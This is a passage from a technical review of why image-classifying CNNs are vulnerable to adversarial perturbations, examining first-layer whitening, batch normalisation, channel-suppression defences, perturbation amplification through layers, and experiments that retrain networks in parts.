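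### How whitening could expose the first layer

Ordinary training also makes the first layer respond more strongly to some faint patterns, which is the partial whitening that Chowers and Weiss found. Together with the account of Tanay and colleagues, their result suggests why the first layer is vulnerable, though this is an inference rather than a published finding.

The perturbation-to-signal ratio is the size of the change in a layer's output divided by the size of the clean output. Suppose image patches have only two components, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, and an attacker adds a change of 0.03 along the second. Full whitening multiplies the second component by 10, and the partial whitening in the earlier table of formula values multiplies it by 6.3.

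| | No whitening | Partial whitening | Full whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical size of the clean signal | √(1² + 0.1²) = 1.00 | √(1² + 0.63²) = 1.18 | √(1² + 1²) = 1.41 |
| Size of the change | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Perturbation-to-signal ratio | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.21 |

Full whitening makes the perturbation about seven times larger relative to the signal, because the second component goes from a negligible part of the image to half of the variance the second layer receives. Along that component, the perturbation is still 30% of the typical clean value in every column. The later layers could undo the effect of whitening by giving the component small weights, so whitening makes the network more vulnerable only if they don't.

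The direction of the perturbation also matters. Under full whitening, a change of 0.03 along the first component would fall from 3% of the signal to about 2%. Whitening therefore helps against some perturbations, but an attacker can choose ones it does not help against. Training stops before the first layer has amplified the faintest patterns, so they are not the most exposed.

The same arithmetic can explain differences between channels. Take two kernels with an l2 norm of 1, each responding to only one of the two components. Their clean outputs have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. If γ is 1 for both, batch normalisation leaves the scale of the first output unchanged and multiplies the second by 10, so the attacker's perturbation of 0.03 becomes 0.3 in the second channel. In general, ‖w‖/σ is large for kernels that put most of their weight on patterns that are faint in photographs.

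This might also account for the correlation with kernel norms. If training gives larger weights to fainter components, kernels tuned to them might have larger norms as well as greater exposure. But Chowers and Weiss's formula does not predict how individual kernels differ. Testing the idea would require the standard deviation of each channel's clean output, which Coppola and Lee do not report.

### Batch normalisation as a cause

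Networks with batch normalisation are less robust than the same networks without it. Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, trained pairs of networks on clean images and attacked them with PGD or a close variant. For ImageNet, they used public pretrained models and counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the model's top five predictions.

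| Network and dataset | Clean accuracy, without → with | Accuracy under attack, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| VGG8, SVHN | 92.6% → 94.5% | 27.1% → 10% |
| VGG8, CIFAR-10 | 87.9% → 88.7% | 52.9% → 35.7% |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 90.4% → 91.5% | 32.8% → 22.0% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.0% → 97.9% | 66.7% → 22.9% |

The scores under attack are well above zero because the budgets were small. For CIFAR-10, the budget was 0.03 with pixel values from −2 to 2, or about 2/255 on the usual scale. Galloway and colleagues say they did not intend a formal security evaluation. Their comparison shows that batch normalisation makes networks less robust to attack, though the networks without it were still vulnerable. Coppola and Lee cite two later studies, from 2021 and 2022, that also found a loss of robustness.

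Galloway and colleagues attribute the effect to the way batch normalisation makes each image's features depend on the other images in its batch during training. They argue that this distorts the distances between images, and that stacking many such layers makes the distortion worse. But depth cannot be the whole explanation, because the fully connected network in the table had only one layer of batch normalisation. *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) instead attributes the effect to the stored means and variances. The network estimates them from clean training images, so they no longer fit once an attack shifts the distribution of its inputs.

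None of these experiments isolated the first layer, which would require removing batch normalisation only after the first convolution. Batch normalisation also applies to all 16 channels of Coppola and Lee's layer, so its presence alone cannot explain why three of them do most of the damage. It could contribute to the difference only through the factor γ/σ, which varies between channels.

### Suppressing the channels that attacks activate

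Several defences are designed to find and suppress harmful channels, but near the end of the network. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021) first compared clean and attacked images in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-18 and a VGG16. In the naturally trained networks, attacked images produced higher average activations and activated the channels more evenly, including many that clean images of the same class rarely activated. Adversarial training mostly corrected the difference in average activation, but attacked images still activated some of the rarely used channels.

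Bai and colleagues' method, channel-wise activation suppressing (CAS), attaches a small extra classifier to a late layer. This classifier learns one weight per channel for each class. During training, the network multiplies each channel by its weight for the correct class. In use, it applies the weights for the class that the extra classifier predicts. When Bai and colleagues combined CAS with adversarial training on CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack at the end of training was 44.74% with CAS and 41.90% without it. At each network's best point during training, accuracy was 47.40% with CAS and 46.58% without it.

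Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *CIFS*, tested CAS again and found no benefit. Their version had two extra classifiers, and they let the attacker choose how to divide the attack between these and the final answer. When 100-step PGD targeted only the final answer, the network's accuracy was 88.24%, higher than its 86.73% on clean images, so the attack was clearly failing to find useful gradients. When it targeted only the first extra classifier, accuracy fell to 43.22%, slightly below that of plain adversarial training. Bai and colleagues had also attacked the extra classifier alone and still measured a small gain, so the two studies disagree, though their networks were not identical.

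Yan and colleagues proposed an alternative, channel-wise importance-based feature selection (CIFS). It uses gradients from an extra classifier to estimate how much each channel supports the two most likely classes, and suppresses channels that lower those classes' scores. Yan and colleagues applied CIFS to the last two blocks of an adversarially trained ResNet-18.

| CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | Adversarial training | With CAS | With CIFS |
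|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images, end of training | 84.56% | 86.73% | 83.86% |
| 100-step PGD, end of training | 44.72% | 43.22% | 48.70% |
| Auto-PGD and a gradient-free attack, end of training | 44.00% | 42.70% | 46.20% |
| 100-step PGD, best point in training | 49.47% | 45.69% | 49.76% |

Most of the gain from CIFS disappears when each network is tested at its best point in training. In a larger network tested this way, CIFS scored 52.03%, below the 54.17% for plain adversarial training. CIFS seems to help mainly by preventing the loss of robustness that often occurs late in adversarial training. *Improving robustness of convolutional neural networks using element-wise activation scaling* (2023) scales individual activations instead, because scaling a whole channel treats all its positions alike.

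Neither CAS nor CIFS has succeeded in early layers. Yan and colleagues chose deep layers because features there are more class-specific. Bai and colleagues tried CAS after the second of ResNet-18's four blocks, where it lowered clean accuracy from 84.27% to 71.89% and accuracy under 20-step PGD from 46.50% to 40.26%. They suggest that shallow layers give poor estimates of each channel's importance. These estimates are probably even worse after the first convolution, where a channel that detects vertical edges helps to recognise both ships and frogs.

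## How does a small change in the first layer grow into a wrong answer?

Coppola and Lee expected a small perturbation in the first layer to grow as it passed through the network. Amplification is this growth relative to the clean signal. If an attack changes the first layer's output by 5% of its size and the tenth layer's output by 50%, the layers in between have amplified the perturbation tenfold. The channel-swapping experiments recorded only the final effect of a first-layer change, but other researchers have measured its effect on intermediate layers.

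### The layer-by-layer bound

When a change is small enough, no ReLU switches on or off, so each layer acts on the change as a matrix. The matrix stretches the change in some directions and shrinks it in others. Its singular values are the stretch factors along a set of perpendicular directions, the singular vectors. Rothauge, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems*, use the standard formula for the result. If a change has a component αₖ along the singular vector with singular value σₖ, its length after the layer is

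√(α₁²σ₁² + α₂²σ₂² + …)

This length is at most the largest singular value times the original length, and it reaches that limit only if the whole change lies along the most stretched direction. A ReLU never increases the difference between two values, so it cannot break the limit. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), which concerns attacks on classifiers of computer-network traffic, states the resulting bound for any ReLU network:

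‖δₗ‖ ≤ σmax(Wₗ) · ‖δₗ₋₁‖

Here δₗ is the change in layer l's output and σmax(Wₗ) is the largest singular value of the layer's weight matrix. Applying the bound to one layer after another gives a limit for the whole network:

‖δ_L‖ ≤ σmax(W_L) · … · σmax(W₂) · ‖δ₁‖

The matrices can include the constant factors of batch normalisation. In a residual network, each shortcut adds a block's input to the output of the layers it bypasses, so the block's factor is at most 1 plus the factor of those layers.

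The paper on network intrusion describes any layer whose largest singular value is above 1 as amplifying a perturbation. Such a layer can amplify only some perturbations and may shrink most others. A layer whose largest singular value is below 1 shrinks every perturbation.

For a deep network, the bound obtained by multiplying the layers' maximum stretch factors is usually far larger than any change an attack can cause. An attack would reach this bound only if the change leaving each layer lay exactly along the direction that the next layer stretches most, and no ReLU removed any part of it. The bound also leaves out the clean signal, which grows along with the perturbation when a layer's weights are larger.

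### An example with five layers

Suppose the first layer outputs 100 numbers, and each of the next five layers doubles the signal in one direction and leaves the other 99 directions unchanged. The clean signal has length 20 and lies entirely in unchanged directions. An attack changes the first layer's output by a vector of length 1, which is 5% of the signal's length. If we ignore the ReLUs, this change grows by at most a factor of 2⁵ = 32, to 160% of the signal's length.

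Whether a change can grow this much depends on which directions the layers double. If all five layers double the same direction, a change along that direction reaches 160%. A random change of the same length has, on average, only a hundredth of its squared length in that direction, so after n layers its typical length is √(0.99 + 0.01 × 4ⁿ) times its original length. If each layer doubles a different direction, perpendicular to the others, no change can more than double over all five layers.

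| Layers passed | Bound | Attack, same direction doubled each time | Random change, same direction doubled each time | Best attack, different direction doubled each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 5.1% | 10% |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 5.4% | 10% |
| 3 | 40% | 40% | 6.4% | 10% |
| 4 | 80% | 80% | 9.4% | 10% |
| 5 | 160% | 160% | 16.8% | 10% |

The two networks have the same bound and the same singular values in every layer. They differ only in the alignment between layers, which a list of singular values does not include.

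An attacker can find the sensitive directions by using the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, without computing singular vectors. Backpropagation computes this gradient by multiplying by the layers' transposed matrices, from the last layer back to the first. Each multiplication enlarges the components that the layer stretches, so the gradient is biased towards changes that the network will amplify. Because the calculation starts from the loss, the gradient is also biased towards changes that affect the answer, whereas random noise has neither bias.

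### Adversarial changes outgrow random ones

Rothauge and colleagues observed this difference in two pretrained CIFAR-10 networks, ResNet-56 and ResNet-110, which are deeper relatives of Coppola and Lee's ResNet-20. They calculated the singular values of each residual unit. Many were 1, as expected when a shortcut copies the input forward, but a fair number were larger. The values hardly differed between images. Over a whole stage, which contains 9 units in ResNet-56 and 18 in ResNet-110, a few singular values were very large. This suggests that the sensitive directions of successive units partly line up.

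They then used the fast gradient sign method to change images so that the network misclassified them, and compared these changes with random noise of the same size. Through the first two of ResNet-110's three stages, both kinds of change mostly grew, and the adversarial ones grew faster. In the third stage, the random changes shrank, while the adversarial ones rose sharply near the end.

The jump was puzzling because units in the third stage have fewer singular values above 1 than earlier units, so they can amplify a change in fewer directions. To explain it, Rothauge and colleagues measured how much of the change lay along each singular vector. At the final unit, the adversarial change lay much closer to the most stretched direction than it did elsewhere in the network. The random change showed no such alignment.

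They plotted the size of the changes for ten images, adjusting for the number of values in the feature maps but not for the strength of the clean signal. Some of the growth may therefore reflect the clean signal getting stronger. However, this cannot explain the difference between adversarial and random changes, because both started from the same clean images.

### The perturbation-to-signal ratio

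In *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness*, Bakiskan, Cekic and Madhow (2022) tracked the ratio of the perturbation to the clean signal through the layers of naturally and adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks under PGD at 8/255. The perturbation grew dramatically in the natural network, whereas adversarial training limited this growth. On a logarithmic scale, the gap between the two networks widened fastest in the early layers and more slowly after that.

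The gap between the two networks widens when the natural network amplifies the perturbation, but also when the adversarially trained network suppresses it. A fast-widening gap in the early layers therefore does not show that the natural network amplifies most there, and it does not contradict the late jump in ResNet-110, which came from comparing layers within one network. Bakiskan and colleagues ran each experiment only once and report no error bars, so the exact shape of the curves is uncertain.

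Their loss figures show how large the change has become by the last layer. The naturally trained ResNet had an average cross-entropy loss of 0.19 on clean images and 38.05 under attack, while the adversarially trained one had losses of 0.50 and 1.63. With ten classes and a confident wrong answer, the loss exceeds the wrong class's logit lead over the correct class by at most 2.3, so this lead averaged about 36 to 38 in the naturally trained network.

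A lead of that size would help explain why swapping three channels can be enough to change the label. In the earlier calculation, when the wrong class led by 15, the swapped channels had to supply 25% of the attack's effect to do this. With a lead of 36, they would need to supply only 12%. This estimate assumes that the ResNet-20 behaves like Bakiskan and colleagues' larger ResNet, and that Auto-PGD goes at least as far past the decision boundary as PGD.

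### Where does most of the growth happen?

The most vulnerable layer varies from network to network. *Layer-wise Regularized Adversarial Training using Layers Sustainability Analysis framework* (Khalooei, Homayounpour and Amirmazlaghani, 2022) measured the same ratio, which it calls the relative error, in four normally trained networks. Its method flags a layer as vulnerable if the layer's ratio exceeds the average over all layers by a chosen number of standard deviations. PGD produced much larger ratios than the fast gradient sign method, and random noise produced the smallest.

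The most vulnerable layer was the third in a small fully connected network and the second in a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The paper is inconsistent about the other two networks, a small digit classifier and a VGG-19. In one passage, the most vulnerable layer is the third in the digit classifier and the first in the VGG-19, but in a later passage it is the first in the digit classifier and the second in the VGG-19.

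The ratio after a layer also reflects the effects of all earlier layers, so the layer with the highest ratio may not be the one that amplifies the perturbation most. Taken at face value, the WideResNet result also means that the perturbation, relative to the signal, was largest near the input and shrank in later layers. A shrinking perturbation can still change the answer if what remains points from the correct class towards another.

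Khalooei and colleagues then trained networks adversarially with an added penalty on the ratio in the flagged layer. The penalty raised the VGG-19's accuracy from 72.21% to 73.35% against the fast gradient sign method with a budget of 0.03. This small gain against a weak attack is little evidence that the flagged layer is the critical one.

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, measured the growth at each step instead of the accumulated ratio. They divided each network into a handful of stages and calculated

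dₖ = (squared length of the change after stage k) / (number of values in that stage's output)

Aₖ = dₖ₊₁ / dₖ

with a tiny constant in the second denominator to avoid division by zero. They applied this to ResNet-18, ResNet-34, VGG-11 and VGG-13 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which gives 12 combinations of network and dataset. To set a normal range for each step, they used random crops, horizontal flips and random noise, and placed the upper limit three standard deviations above the average.

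At least one step exceeded its limit for 87.51% of attacked images, compared with 3.57% of harmlessly altered ones. The rate varied by attack, from 99.94% for PGD to about 76% for an attack using Carlini and Wagner's loss. On average, the largest Aₖ made up 70.17% of the sum of all the Aₖ for an attacked image. The step where it most often occurred depended on the dataset and the design:

| Dataset | ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 | VGG-11 and VGG-13 |
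|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Final features to logits | Final features to logits |
| CIFAR-100 | Third to fourth group of residual blocks | Fourth to fifth stage |
| ImageNet | Third to fourth group of residual blocks | Input to first stage |

In 10 of the 12 combinations, the largest growth usually came late in the network. In the two ImageNet VGGs, it came in the first stage, which includes the first convolution.

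The 70% figure overstates how concentrated the growth is, because it is a share of the sum of the growth factors, and these factors multiply. If four steps had factors of 4, 4, 4 and 28, the largest would make up 70% of the sum, but the other three would together multiply the squared change by 64.

Dividing by the number of values could also explain part of the table. A ResNet-18 reduces its last feature maps to 512 numbers before computing the logits. If the total squared change stays the same in that last step, the average per value rises 51-fold with the ten logits of CIFAR-10, rises fivefold with the 100 logits of CIFAR-100, and falls with the 1,000 logits of ImageNet. This matches the table, where the step to the logits comes first only on CIFAR-10. The division matters less for detecting attacked images, the purpose for which Yun and colleagues built their measure, because they compare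 each step with its own normal range. They describe the concentration of growth as an empirical hypothesis that depends on the setting.

### Does an earlier change grow more?

A change in the first layer passes through more layers than a change in the tenth, so it has more opportunities to grow. Li (2026), in *Learning to Perturb Hidden Representations for Generalizable Deep Learning*, puts this in a proposition. If Kₗ is the largest factor by which the layers after layer l can stretch any change, then a change of length ε at layer l alters the logits by at most

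Kₗ · ε

Li adds that Kₗ is typically larger for earlier layers and concludes that the network amplifies changes there more strongly. The inequality follows from the definition of Kₗ, but the conclusion depends on the claim about earlier layers, which Li assumes without measuring. If the second layer halved every change, K₁ would be at most half of K₂, and the maximum growth of a first-layer change would be smaller than that of a second-layer change. Even where Kₗ is larger for early layers, it is an upper limit that a particular attack may not approach.

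In *Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks*, Tarawneh (2026) assumes instead that a change of a given relative size has the same relative effect on the logits whichever hidden layer it starts in. Depth matters in this theory only because Tarawneh adds random noise to the weights and activations of every layer, so a deeper network receives more noise. Tarawneh wanted to find out how coarsely one can round a network's numbers before its accuracy collapses.

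The measurements partly supported the assumption. In plain fully connected networks, the hidden layers contributed roughly equally to the noise in the output, and doubling the depth increased the overall amplification by about 46%. Depth had less effect in trained CNNs. In a plain CNN for CIFAR-10, doubling the depth changed the amplification by about −2%, with a 95% interval from −7% to +4%. Noise enters at more places in a deeper network, so the nearly constant amplification means that these CNNs slightly dampened the noise on its way to the output. In a residual CNN with unscaled branches, amplification rose by about 6% per doubling of depth.

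Tarawneh's results are evidence against the idea that depth alone makes CNNs amplify every early disturbance. They do not apply directly to attacks, since the noise was random, and the networks had no batch normalisation. In the five-layer example, a random change barely grows over the first two layers, while the change caused by the attack quadruples. A CNN can likewise be stable on average but greatly amplify first-layer changes in a few directions.

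### Growth rates after robust training

Researchers have published growth rates for individual layers of robustly trained networks. In *Certified Training*, Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) studied networks whose robustness can be proved, not only tested with attacks. The proof gives every pixel value an interval, for example its clean value plus or minus 2/255, then calculates an interval for every value in the next layer, and so on up to the logits. If the correct class's logit is the highest for all values in the final intervals, no attack that stays within the pixel intervals can succeed.

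A linear layer multiplies the half-width of its input intervals by the l1 norm of each output's weights, just as a kernel's l1 norm limits how far an l∞ attacker can shift a first-layer channel. Müller and colleagues averaged this growth rate over each layer's outputs. They compared three versions of a seven-layer CNN trained on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of up to 2/255. The first used PGD adversarial training. The second used interval bound propagation (IBP), which trains on intervals covering the full perturbation budget. The third used their own method, SABR, which trains on intervals covering a small region around an attacked image.

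| Layer | PGD | SABR | IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 4.56 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Convolution 2 | 11.88 | 3.21 | 2.54 |
| Convolution 3 | 11.29 | 4.19 | 17.81 |
| Convolution 4 | 20.86 | 4.48 | 6.60 |
| Convolution 5 | 22.47 | 5.62 | 31.77 |
| Fully connected 1 | 30.60 | 19.52 | 32.25 |
| Fully connected 2 | 40.07 | 34.32 | 97.20 |
| Product of the seven | 350 million | 170,000 | 19 million |

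None of these networks was trained naturally, so the table provides no baseline for naturally trained networks. It does show that growth rates can differ greatly between early and late layers, and that training on intervals reduces them most in the early layers. Compared with the PGD network, the first layer's rate is six to seven times lower in the SABR and IBP networks, while the last layer's rate is only slightly lower with SABR and more than twice as high with IBP.

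Individual rates also depend on the arbitrary scale of each layer's output. The products in the last row do not, but they leave out the ReLUs. A ReLU stops the growth completely if it outputs zero over the whole interval, as most ReLUs in IBP networks do. This helps explain how a network with a product of 19 million can still be provably robust.

The products also show how loose such bounds can be. For the PGD network, multiplying the product of 350 million by a budget of 2/255 gives a bound of about 2.8 million on how far the logits can move. Even if each of the six ReLU layers halved the intervals, the bound would still be about 43,000. But in Bakiskan and colleagues' naturally trained ResNet, an actual attack at four times the budget put the wrong class ahead by less than 40. The intervals are so wide because the calculation lets every value in a layer reach its extreme independently of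 the others, but the values depend on the same pixels, and pushing one to its limit usually keeps others from reaching theirs.

### How much of the damage depends on later layers?

If rₗ is the perturbation-to-signal ratio after layer l, the ratio at the logits is

r_L = r₁ × (r₂/r₁) × (r₃/r₂) × … × (r_L/r_L₋₁)

A pixel attack has to pass through the first layer, so it can succeed only if r₁ is above zero. A positive r₁ does not guarantee success, because the same value can lead to very different results. In the five-layer example, a 5% change grew to 160%, 16.8% or 10% of the signal by the end, depending on its direction and on the later layers.

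Because the factors multiply, halving r₁ or any one later factor would halve the final ratio if the other factors stayed the same. In practice they would change, because an attacker would search again and might find a direction that the modified layer lets through or that later layers stretch more. Reducing the first layer's response to one pattern may therefore lower the final ratio by less than the formula implies.

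The ResNet-20's collapse after three channel swaps thus depends on the nineteen later layers as well as the three kernels. Measuring how much a perturbation grows in a trained network cannot separate the kernels' effect from that of the later layers, so Bakiskan and colleagues also retrained some layers adversarially while keeping others fixed.

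## Is the first layer the source of the vulnerability or only where it enters?

Every pixel attack passes through the first convolution, so finding a disturbance there does not prove that the layer causes the vulnerability. It may be the cause. Natural training may give it kernels that respond strongly to patterns an attacker can add, producing feature maps that the later layers cannot repair. Alternatively, the first layer may only pass on a small change, as any layer that transmits an image must, and the later layers may turn that change into a wrong answer.

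The two readings predict opposite results for networks that combine natural and adversarial training. If the first layer is the source, a network with a naturally trained first layer should stay vulnerable even when its other layers train on attacked images, and a network with an adversarially trained first layer should be fairly robust even when the rest trains on clean images. If the vulnerability only enters through the first layer, the first of these networks should be robust and the second vulnerable. Coppola and Lee's swaps cannot distinguish the two readings because they changed the layer's output but none of the weights. Retraining part of a network is a more direct test.

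### Retraining a network in parts

Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, divided ResNets and VGGs into six modules each. They trained a whole network either naturally or adversarially, then randomly reinitialized the modules on one side of a chosen cut-off point. They retrained those modules with the other method, natural or adversarial, while keeping the rest frozen. For CIFAR-10, adversarial training used seven steps of PGD at 8/255, and the final test used 200 steps.

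The CIFAR-10 networks were robust only if their early modules had been adversarially trained. Adversarially retraining just the late modules of a natural network did not make it robust. Retraining just the first two modules of a robust network on clean images removed its robustness but barely changed its clean accuracy. Siddiqui and Breuel also tested every combination of adversarially and naturally trained modules in a ResNet-18. The median robust accuracy again dropped whenever the initial modules lacked adversarial training.

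"Early" here means more than the first convolution. When Siddiqui and Breuel moved the cut-off one layer at a time through the ResNet-18, the gains levelled off only after about seven layers. They say in one place that the first layer brought the largest gain, but in another that no single layer contributed significantly and the contributions accumulated. Later modules mattered more on the larger pictures of Imagenette than on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet the middle modules of a ResNet-50 also played a dominant role. Siddiqui and Breuel suggest that objects fill more of a large picture, so recognising them requires layers that cover larger patches. The ImageNet experiment also used a weaker, single-step attack for training and half the perturbation budget, which makes the shift harder to interpret.

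They then compared the features of clean and attacked images inside a ResNet-50, using two-dimensional maps of feature vectors. In the naturally trained network, the two groups already differed after the first block and hardly overlapped after the fourth. In the adversarially trained network, they nearly coincided. This suggests that attacks on natural networks produce feature vectors that ordinary images do not, rather than imitating the features of another class. The comparison does not show how much of the separation after the fourth block comes from the first layer's weights and how much from the layers in between.

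In another experiment, they reset single layers of a trained ResNet-50 without retraining it. Resetting an early layer of a naturally trained network tended to make it more robust, which they took as a sign that training creates the vulnerability. But resetting a layer usually also lowers clean accuracy. A CIFAR-10 network that labels every image "ship" scores 10% under any attack, more than a working naturally trained network, so a rise in robust accuracy may only mean that the network's output no longer depends on its input.

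### The first convolution alone

Bakiskan and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment, splitting the network after every layer, so their tables include the case where the early part is only the first convolution. They label each network with a four-character code. The first character is A or N, for adversarial or natural training of the early layers. The second is 1 if those layers keep their weights from the first round of training, and 2 if they start again from random weights in a second round. The last two characters describe the later layers in the same way.

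N1A2, for example, starts as a fully natural network. The experimenters freeze its early layers, reset the later ones and train those on attacked images. Retraining changes the results slightly even when the type of training stays the same, so N1N2 and A1A2 serve as controls. With the cut-off directly after the first convolution, the networks performed as follows under 100-step PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10:

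| First convolution | All later layers | Code | ResNet: loss | ResNet: accuracy | VGG: loss | VGG: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Natural | N1N2 | 37.88 | 0.00% | 61.17 | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | Natural | A1N2 | 37.96 | 0.00% | 57.73 | 0.00% |
| Natural | Adversarial | N1A2 | 1.67 | 47.59% | 2.36 | 41.93% |
| Adversarial | Adversarial | A1A2 | 1.68 | 48.36% | 2.33 | 42.44% |

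How the first convolution was trained made almost no difference to the loss. A ResNet with a natural first convolution and adversarially trained later layers had a loss of 1.67, compared with 1.63 for a network adversarially trained once, as a whole. A ResNet with a robust network's first convolution and natural later layers had a loss of 37.96, compared with 38.05 for the original natural network. The VGG's loss varied more, but within the range that retraining causes. It was 57.73 with an adversarially trained first convolution and 61.17 without one, while the original natural VGG had a loss of 57.89.

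Both results are what we would expect if the first layer is only where the vulnerability enters, since a network can be robust with naturally trained kernels and vulnerable despite adversarially trained ones. Later layers can probably work with either kind because a wide first layer discards little of the image, which is also why deep networks classify clean images well with a frozen random first layer. Coppola and Lee's ResNet-20 has only 16 kernels for the 27 values in a patch, so its first layer must discard some information, which might make it harder for later layers to compensate for natural kernels.

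### The part that trains last

The results differ when the early layers are retrained instead. The next table gives the ResNet's accuracy under attack for both kinds of mixed network, each built in two orders. The ResNet has 17 convolutions, not counting those on its shortcuts.

| Convolutions in the early part | Early adversarial, later natural: later part trains last (A1N2) | Early adversarial, later natural: early part trains last (A2N1) | Early natural, later adversarial: later part trains last (N1A2) | Early natural, later adversarial: early part trains last (N2A1) |
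|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00% | 0.51% | 47.59% | 13.44% |
| 5 | 1.43% | 13.58% | 43.10% | 0.21% |
| 9 | 12.47% | 29.83% | 17.45% | 0.00% |
| 13 | 29.34% | 45.81% | Did not learn | 0.05% |

A natural first convolution followed by adversarially trained layers gives 47.59% or 13.44%, depending only on which part was trained last. Robustness therefore depends on how the first convolution's kernels and the later weights fit together, not on the first convolution alone.

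A small example shows why the order matters. Suppose a faint pattern in the image slightly improves clean accuracy, and the network's total gain for that pattern is the first layer's gain multiplied by that of the later layers. Natural training produces a total gain of 10, and adversarial training produces a total gain of 1. If a natural first layer with a gain of 10 stays frozen, adversarial retraining can reduce the later gain to 0.1, which brings the total to 1. If robust later layers with a gain of 1 stay frozen while the first layer retrains on clean images, the first layer's gain can rise to 10, which brings the total to 10. The clean loss does not penalize this increase, and the frozen layers cannot compensate for it.

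Adversarially retraining the first 13 convolutions, with the natural layers behind them frozen, gave 45.81% robust accuracy, close to the 48.38% from full adversarial training. Retraining only the first convolution this way lowered clean accuracy from 94.53% to 48.80% and raised robust accuracy only to 0.51%. That layer can only reweight the 27 values of a small patch, so it probably cannot remove what the attacker exploits without also removing what the later layers need.

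Later layers that are trained last, on attacked images, compensate almost completely for one naturally trained convolution and fairly well for five. With nine, accuracy falls to 17.45%, and with 13 the network never does better than chance. In the VGG, this failure begins at four natural convolutions. Bakiskan and colleagues attribute it to the perturbation growing as it passes through the frozen natural layers, which leaves the later ones with inputs too distorted to learn from. So if the early part of a network is a source of vulnerability, that source spans several layers.

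### Why single layers give a different ranking

Bakiskan and colleagues also took an adversarially trained network and retrained one layer at a time on clean images, keeping every other layer frozen. They then measured the network's accuracy under attack.

| Convolution retrained on clean images | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|
| First | 14.09% | 11.62% |
| Second | 15.99% | 2.14% |
| Third | 13.40% | 9.50% |
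| Sixth | 15.79% | 20.73% |
| Eighth | 26.94% | 28.09% |
| Control: first, retrained on attacked images | 48.14% | 42.24% |

Retraining the ResNet's last convolution did much less damage and left 39.17%. This test puts the first convolution among the most important layers, although that layer hardly mattered when all the later layers could retrain. The results are compatible because 16 convolutions adapted to the natural kernels in the earlier test. Here the later layers stay fixed and receive feature maps unlike those they trained on, from a layer whose training did not discourage fragile patterns. The single-layer test measures how much harm a layer can do when it alone changes. Even by that measure the first convolution is not special, since the second and third in the VGG do more harm.

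One condition appears in both sets of experiments, because retraining a one-layer early part is the same as retraining the first layer alone. The ResNet's robust accuracy with a natural first convolution was 13.44% in one set and 14.09% in the other. Its clean accuracy with an adversarially retrained first convolution was 48.80% and 58.34%. This accidental repeat is a reason not to read much into small differences, at least where a network is close to breaking down.

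Their conclusion that early layers matter most is based mainly on the loss. When they froze the first five convolutions of a robust ResNet and retrained the rest naturally, the loss under attack was 19.77, about halfway between the natural network's 38.05 and the robust network's 1.63. Accuracy rose only from 0% to 1.43%. They prefer the loss because accuracy can stay at zero while a network becomes less confident in its wrong answers. That is a good reason to use the loss for tracing small effects, but a lower loss does not necessarily mean more correct answers.

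The late layers strongly affect accuracy under attack. With 13 robust convolutions frozen, retraining the last four and the final classifier on clean images cut that accuracy to 29.34%, compared with 45.13% in the control. Siddiqui and Breuel's claim that retraining only the early layers is both necessary and sufficient for robustness therefore holds only if the later layers are not retrained on clean images afterwards. The gains also levelled off at a deeper layer in this ResNet than in theirs. Adversarially retraining the first seven convolutions gave 26.72% accuracy under attack, and retraining the first ten gave 41.06%.

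### Scores, noise and repairs

Other methods also point to the early layers, but most do not isolate the first layer's weights. In *Understanding and Diagnosing Vulnerability under Adversarial Attacks*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2020) tried to measure how much each layer of a digit classifier contributes to its failure under attack. For each layer, they trained a generator to turn the layer's output into a realistic digit that keeps the information relevant to the classification. They then gave each generator the layer's features for attacked images and had the classifier label the resulting digits. They defined a layer's vulnerability as the drop in accuracy from the layer before.

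In a naturally trained network, the first convolution accounted for 47.4 percentage points, the second for about 26 and the fourth for 11.7. In an adversarially trained network, the first accounted for 4.9. These figures are the clearest numerical support for treating the first layer as the source of the vulnerability, but the scoring tends to overstate its contribution. No layer precedes it, so its score is the whole shortfall from 100%, including any generator errors and any damage already present in the pixels. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, the damage to the pixels may not be small. A generator working directly from the attacked pixels would have provided the missing baseline.

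*Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) adds adversarial noise to hidden layers during training. Backpropagation already computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every hidden value, so the method stores these gradients, scales them and adds them to the layers' outputs in the next forward pass. It repeats this a few times for each batch and needs no adversarial images. In a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, adding noise to the four shallowest layers worked best, and also adding it to deeper layers brought no further gain. When only one layer received noise, the network was less robust the deeper that layer was.

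This result fits the view that the vulnerability only enters at the first layer at least as well as the view that it originates there. The noise is added after a layer's convolution, so noise in the first layer mainly trains the later layers to tolerate disturbances, while noise in the thirteenth layer trains only the end of the network to do so. Noise in early layers could therefore help the most just because it reaches the most layers.

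In a test closer to single-layer retraining, Liu and colleagues also replaced one layer's stored batch-normalisation means and variances with those of an ordinary network. Robustness fell most when the layer was shallow. Their comparisons between layers used only the fast gradient sign method, and the trained VGG-16 did less well under PGD, a stronger attack. Its accuracy under PGD was 28.9%, compared with 41.4% for PGD adversarial training, though its clean accuracy was higher, at 91.7% against 83.1%.

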